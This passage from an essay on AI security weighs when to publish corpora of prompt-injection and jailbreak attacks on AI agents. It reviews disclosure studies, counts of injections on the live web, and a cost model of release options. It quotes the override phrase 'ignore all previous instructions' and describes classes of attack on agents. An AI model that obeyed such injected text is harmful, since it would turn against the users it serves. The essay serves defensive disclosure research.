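After 90 days, the corpus staff run the attack again. Suppose it now succeeds three times in 100 against OpenAI's agent and never against Google's or Anthropic's, while the released copies of the open-weight model remain as vulnerable as before. Zero successes in 100 runs is still consistent with a true success rate of about 3%. The staff need to decide beforehand what rate they will tolerate and how many runs they will do, or each company will argue for a standard that its own agent meets.

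At that point the corpus can publish a description of the attack, even if the attack text is still too dangerous to release. The description could include the class of technique, the tool the attack abused and the permission rule that stops it. This lets users protect themselves if the developer has not replied. Success rates for named products would also be useful to customers, but they would show attackers which product to try.

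The full text could go to approved defence researchers first and to the public later. Public release could wait until the hosted agents meet the agreed rate, the open-weight developer has released a more resistant version, and product makers have had time to switch to it. Waiting until no vulnerable copy of the open-weight model remains would mean never publishing. The corpus could withhold an attack that runs malicious code for longer than one that hides an email. If the text leaks early, the staff should publish the temporary defence at once, because secrecy no longer protects people who haven't been warned.

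## How much published attacks help attackers

Maintainers who keep an attack secret for months assume that publishing it would give attackers uplift, meaning more attacks than they would have carried out anyway. Suppose thieves would rob 400 users with an attack they already share, and 500 if a corpus published it. The uplift is the extra 100 robberies. Nobody can observe both numbers for the same attack, so every estimate depends on comparing different attacks or different periods.

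Defenders also read what a corpus publishes. If they fix the weakness quickly enough, total losses can fall even though some attackers have gained.

### When publication favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more from published research. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments work for software because its flaws are usually easy to fix, which may not be true in other fields.

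Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered its contents themselves or cannot use them. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made code lets people with very little skill benefit too. Kurakin and colleagues' tests on Gemini fit this pattern, since a fixed database of old strategies helped only the weaker automated attacker.

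How much publishing an attack helps defenders depends largely on whether a good fix exists and how fast it spreads. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and deliver it by automatic update. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

Fixes can spread slowly in software too. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, reposted in 2026, used scans from nearly 500 organisations up to 2020. The organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their vulnerabilities in Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP.

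Some attacks on agents are easier to fix than others. If a permission rule can block the harmful action, the developer of a hosted agent can add that rule for every user at once. If the only remedy is retraining, some attacks will still get through, especially on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The same attack text could therefore be fairly safe to publish if it targets one agent but dangerous if it targets another.

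Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But one of their main examples is a phone fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice. It exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which no patch can fix. Attacks on agents exploit software, so the conclusion only partly applies to them.

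They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every research group relied on it, all of them would publish, so they want each group to ask what it would like the whole field to do. This is a sensible rule for an attack that only a few researchers know, but it matters less for texts that are already public. Hong and colleagues assembled their jailbreak collection from existing sources, so withholding it would mainly have slowed attackers down by making them visit those sources themselves. The researchers also released more than a million harmless prompts, which help defenders measure false alarms and are of little use to attackers.

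### What happens after a software flaw becomes public

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Bilge and Dumitras describe their 2012 study of 18 flaws that attackers had used before the public knew about them. They had records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. For each known flaw, they identified malicious files that exploited it, then searched the download records for the earliest date any of those files appeared.

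The attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. After disclosure, between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files exploiting these flaws appeared in the records each day, and the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times.

Disclosure may not have caused all of this growth. The study has no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, and attackers already considered these 18 worth using. Attacks using 15 of them had reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers before disclosure, so even a moderate number of later attacks would look like a huge increase. Some of the new files may also have been repackaged copies of old ones, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains the whole rise.

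Publishing an attack corpus is closer to releasing exploit code, which shows attackers how to use a flaw, than to disclosing only that the flaw exists. Cyentia Institute's first *Prioritization to Prediction* report found that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code existed, and that detected attacks rose fivefold when the code was released.

Volume 7 covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers therefore exploited 20% of the flaws with public code (1.3 / 6.5) and about 2.6% of those without it (2.4 / 93.5). Exploited flaws with public code drew almost 15 times as much attack activity as exploited flaws without it, across six times as many organisations.

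The Cyentia Institute, whose work a security vendor commissioned, concludes that publishing exploit code helps attackers more than defenders. But dangerous flaws attract both researchers and criminals, so flaws with published code could be exploited more often even if the code doesn't help attackers. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flaws, 100 are in popular programs and 900 are in obscure ones. Researchers publish code for half of the popular group and 5% of the obscure group. Criminals ignore the code, and exploit 40% of the popular group and 1% of the obscure group. They will have exploited about 21.5% of the flaws with code and 3.2% of those without, a nearly sevenfold difference that publication did not cause.

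When the Cyentia Institute limited the comparison to flaws that let an attacker run code on a victim's computer remotely, the gap in activity grew from 15 times to nearly 30. Limiting the comparison makes the two groups more alike, but some of those flaws are still in much more popular programs than others.

The timing of attacks is better evidence. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average than when the patch came first. Organisations also took longer to fix these flaws, 63 days on average compared with 53 for the others, which counts against the argument that early release makes defenders hurry. Even here the two groups of flaws may differ in other ways, since code may tend to come out early when a software maker is slow to respond.

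Attackers often don't need a publication to learn about a flaw. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a count of 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023. Attackers had used 97 of them as zero-days, meaning before defenders had a fix. Publishing such a flaw can bring in new attackers, but the original ones already know about it.

### Earlier attacks, or more of them?

Ransbotham and Mitra's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that finders announced publicly right away with flaws first reported privately. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 companies. Attacks on the immediately announced flaws began sooner and reached a larger share of the possible targets, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

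In an article for LSE's business blog, Ransbotham and Mitra infer that immediate disclosure also made defenders act sooner, because attackers move on when an attack stops working. But equal numbers of attacks may not mean equal harm. Alerts mostly record attempts, and an early attempt is more likely to reach a system that is not yet protected.

Immediate disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws, possibly because attackers took advantage of overstretched security staff. A corpus that released thousands of working attacks on one day could create the same problem.

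More disclosure does not always bring more attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was then far better than public models at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these companies with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which could not get the model. The US companies' disclosures more than doubled relative to the other group's, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

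Mosk attributes this to the companies finding flaws before attackers did. The companies also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and the public record of a flaw lists the product, the severity and the type of weakness, which is much less than a working attack. The result therefore supports publishing descriptions of weaknesses that a developer can fix promptly, but it provides little evidence about the effect of releasing attack texts that still work.

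### Prompt injections on the live web

For attacks on agents, researchers have counted the injections on the web, but this does not show how many are there because of a publication. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two further sources raised the total to 15,387.

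Only 13 of these injections were attempts to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, was an instruction to return random numbers. Thousands of others came from people trying to stop AI systems from reusing their personal information or copyrighted text, or to find out whether a visitor was a bot. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total, so most of the injections are near-duplicates, as in many attack collections.

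Most published attacks would fail. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing injections, the models obeyed the injections at most 8% of the time. That figure came from smaller models reading plain text. When the models could see the page's structure, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

The injections do resemble published ones. About 99% tell the model to abandon its task, often with some version of "ignore all previous instructions". That phrase was already familiar by 2023, when the HackAPrompt organisers played on it in the title of their paper. But some resemblance is inevitable, because Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases based on published attacks and would have missed an injection with original wording.

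In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google reported on a similar search and considered whether attackers were using more recent research. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, and instructions meant to guide or deter AI systems. It found few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the data-theft prompts researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many there were.

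This is the closest available evidence that publishing advanced injections gave attackers little help, at least on the public web up to February 2026. However, Google also searched for known phrases, and its archive leaves out most social media. Neither search covered email, where the security firm Barracuda has since found injections in phishing messages.

Criminals may also have ignored the published attacks because agents could not yet do much that was worth exploiting. Google expects more and better attacks as agents become more capable. So even if an attack published in 2025 didn't help criminals at first, it might help them later, provided it still works.

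### Old weaknesses, cheaper attacks

A tool can increase the number of attacks without making new kinds possible. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software designed for red teaming. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and attackers could carry out more of them.

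These were attacks on ordinary computer systems, so they are not evidence about prompt injection. They do show why uplift is better measured by attacks and losses than by capabilities. If red-teaming software lets a criminal attack 100 companies for what it used to cost to attack one, it provides a lot of uplift, even though the criminal could already have attacked any of them. The NCSC's findings do not show how much of the rise came from this software and how much from better models.

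Stored attacks can also help train automated attackers. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used open jailbreak datasets to train a model that writes new test attacks.

### Nobody has measured the uplift from a corpus

None of these studies measures how much an open attack corpus helps attackers. The software studies concern flaws and exploit code, the web searches count injections without tracing where attackers got them, and the NCSC's report concerns tools. Claims that a particular release was harmless or dangerous are therefore mostly judgements based on comparison with other fields.

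Measuring uplift would require data on how often attackers use particular texts before and after publication, compared with similar texts that stayed private. A large email provider could start by comparing how often the LLMail-Inject texts appear in its records before and after their release. Maintainers of a new corpus could run a stronger test by releasing a random half of a batch of mild attacks, then asking providers how often each half appeared in real traffic over the next six months. Exact matches would miss reworded attacks, so providers would also need to search for texts with similar meanings.

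### What a corpus might release

How much a corpus helps attackers also depends on what it releases. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a new idea mainly helps skilled attackers, who can work out the details, while ready-made code helps less skilled ones. The table applies this distinction to attacks on agents.

| What the corpus releases | Attackers who could gain most | How defenders could use it |
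|---|---|---|
| Names and descriptions of techniques | Skilled people who had not thought of them | To find gaps in their own tests |
| Attacks that worked on retired models | People willing to try old texts on new models | To train models and run regression tests |
| Attacks that work on current models | Anyone who can copy a text | To reproduce a weakness and check a fix |
| A program that generates new attacks | People with some skill and computing power | To test their own agents with fresh attacks |

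Technique names probably help attackers the least, especially when the techniques already appear in published papers. MLCommons publishes its taxonomy of techniques but keeps its choice of attacks secret.

Publishing attacks on retired models can still help attackers, because some also work on newer models. More than a fifth of the LLMail-Inject attacks that the organisers replayed worked on GPT-5, which is newer than the models they were written for. Maintainers should therefore test old attacks on current models before treating them as obsolete, much as Gray Swan tested its 95 attacks before releasing them.

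An attack text that works loses much of its value to attackers once developers fix the weakness it exploits. A program that generates attacks can stay useful for longer because people can run it against the next model. Small defence teams also lack attack generators more than anything else, as Kurakin and colleagues found when they looked for openly available ones to compare with their own. Giving only approved researchers access to a generator would reduce the risk, but teams without approval would still have no strong way to test their agents.

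### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a corpus holds a working attack on an email assistant that 1,000 companies use. A permission rule would stop the attack, but each company has to switch it on. The assistant will be replaced in 50 weeks. These figures and the ones below are invented:

- Some criminals already know the attack and cost each unprotected company $100 a week on average.
- If the corpus publishes the text, additional attackers cost each unprotected company another $100 a week.
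- Five weeks after publication, 80% of the companies switch on the rule. The others never do.

If the maintainers say nothing, no company acts, and losses come to $5 million (1,000 × $100 × 50). To see what publication changes, let *N* be the number of companies, *b* the existing weekly loss, *x* the added weekly loss, *a* the share of companies that act, *t* the weeks they take and *H* the weeks until the assistant is replaced. Then

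losses averted = *aNb*(*H* − *t*),

losses added = *Nx*[*at* + (1 − *a*)*H*].

Publication prevents $3.6 million in losses and adds $1.4 million, so it saves $2.2 million overall. The 200 companies that never switch on the rule bear $1 million of the added losses. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Losses averted | Losses added | Overall effect |
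|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6m | $1.4m | Saves $2.2m |
| Companies take 10 weeks to act, not 5 | $3.2m | $1.8m | Saves $1.4m |
| Existing attacks cost $20 a week, not $100 | $0.72m | $1.4m | Costs $0.68m |
| Only 50% of companies act, not 80% | $2.25m | $2.75m | Costs $0.5m |
| New attackers add $300 a week, not $100 | $3.6m | $4.2m | Costs $0.6m |

Publication would instead do more harm than good if few criminals already used the attack. With the other figures unchanged, this happens when existing attacks cost each company less than about $39 a week. If no criminal knows the attack or would have found it, publication prevents no losses. A slow response matters less, since companies would have to take almost 19 weeks to act before publication became harmful.

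In the model, new attackers arrive at full strength on the first day. Software attacks usually spread more slowly. According to Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, defenders fix half of their vulnerable systems within about a month of a patch, while attackers take about 2.5 months to reach half of their eventual spread. The calculation therefore probably overstates the added losses in the early weeks. It also omits the text's value for training future models, which would be a reason to publish.

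Maintainers can also warn companies privately before publishing. Suppose they do, and 60% of the companies switch on the rule after five weeks. If the maintainers then publish either the full text or a description of the technique and the rule that stops it, another 20% switch it on after five more weeks. The full text adds $100 a week to each unprotected company's losses, as before, while the description adds $20.

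| What the maintainers do | Saving compared with silence |
|---|---|
| Publish the full text at once | $2.2m |
| Warn companies privately, then publish the full text | $2.5m |
| Warn companies privately and publish nothing | $2.7m |
| Warn companies privately, then publish a description | $3.3m |

Publishing the full text after the private warning makes things slightly worse, because the 200 companies that never act face 45 weeks of extra attacks. Publishing the description instead leads the same number of companies to act and gives attackers less to work with.

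The private warning saves this much only if it stays private. If criminals got the text on the first day and the maintainers still published nothing, the saving would fall from $2.7 million to $0.4 million, because the 400 companies that ignored the warning would stay exposed for the full 50 weeks.
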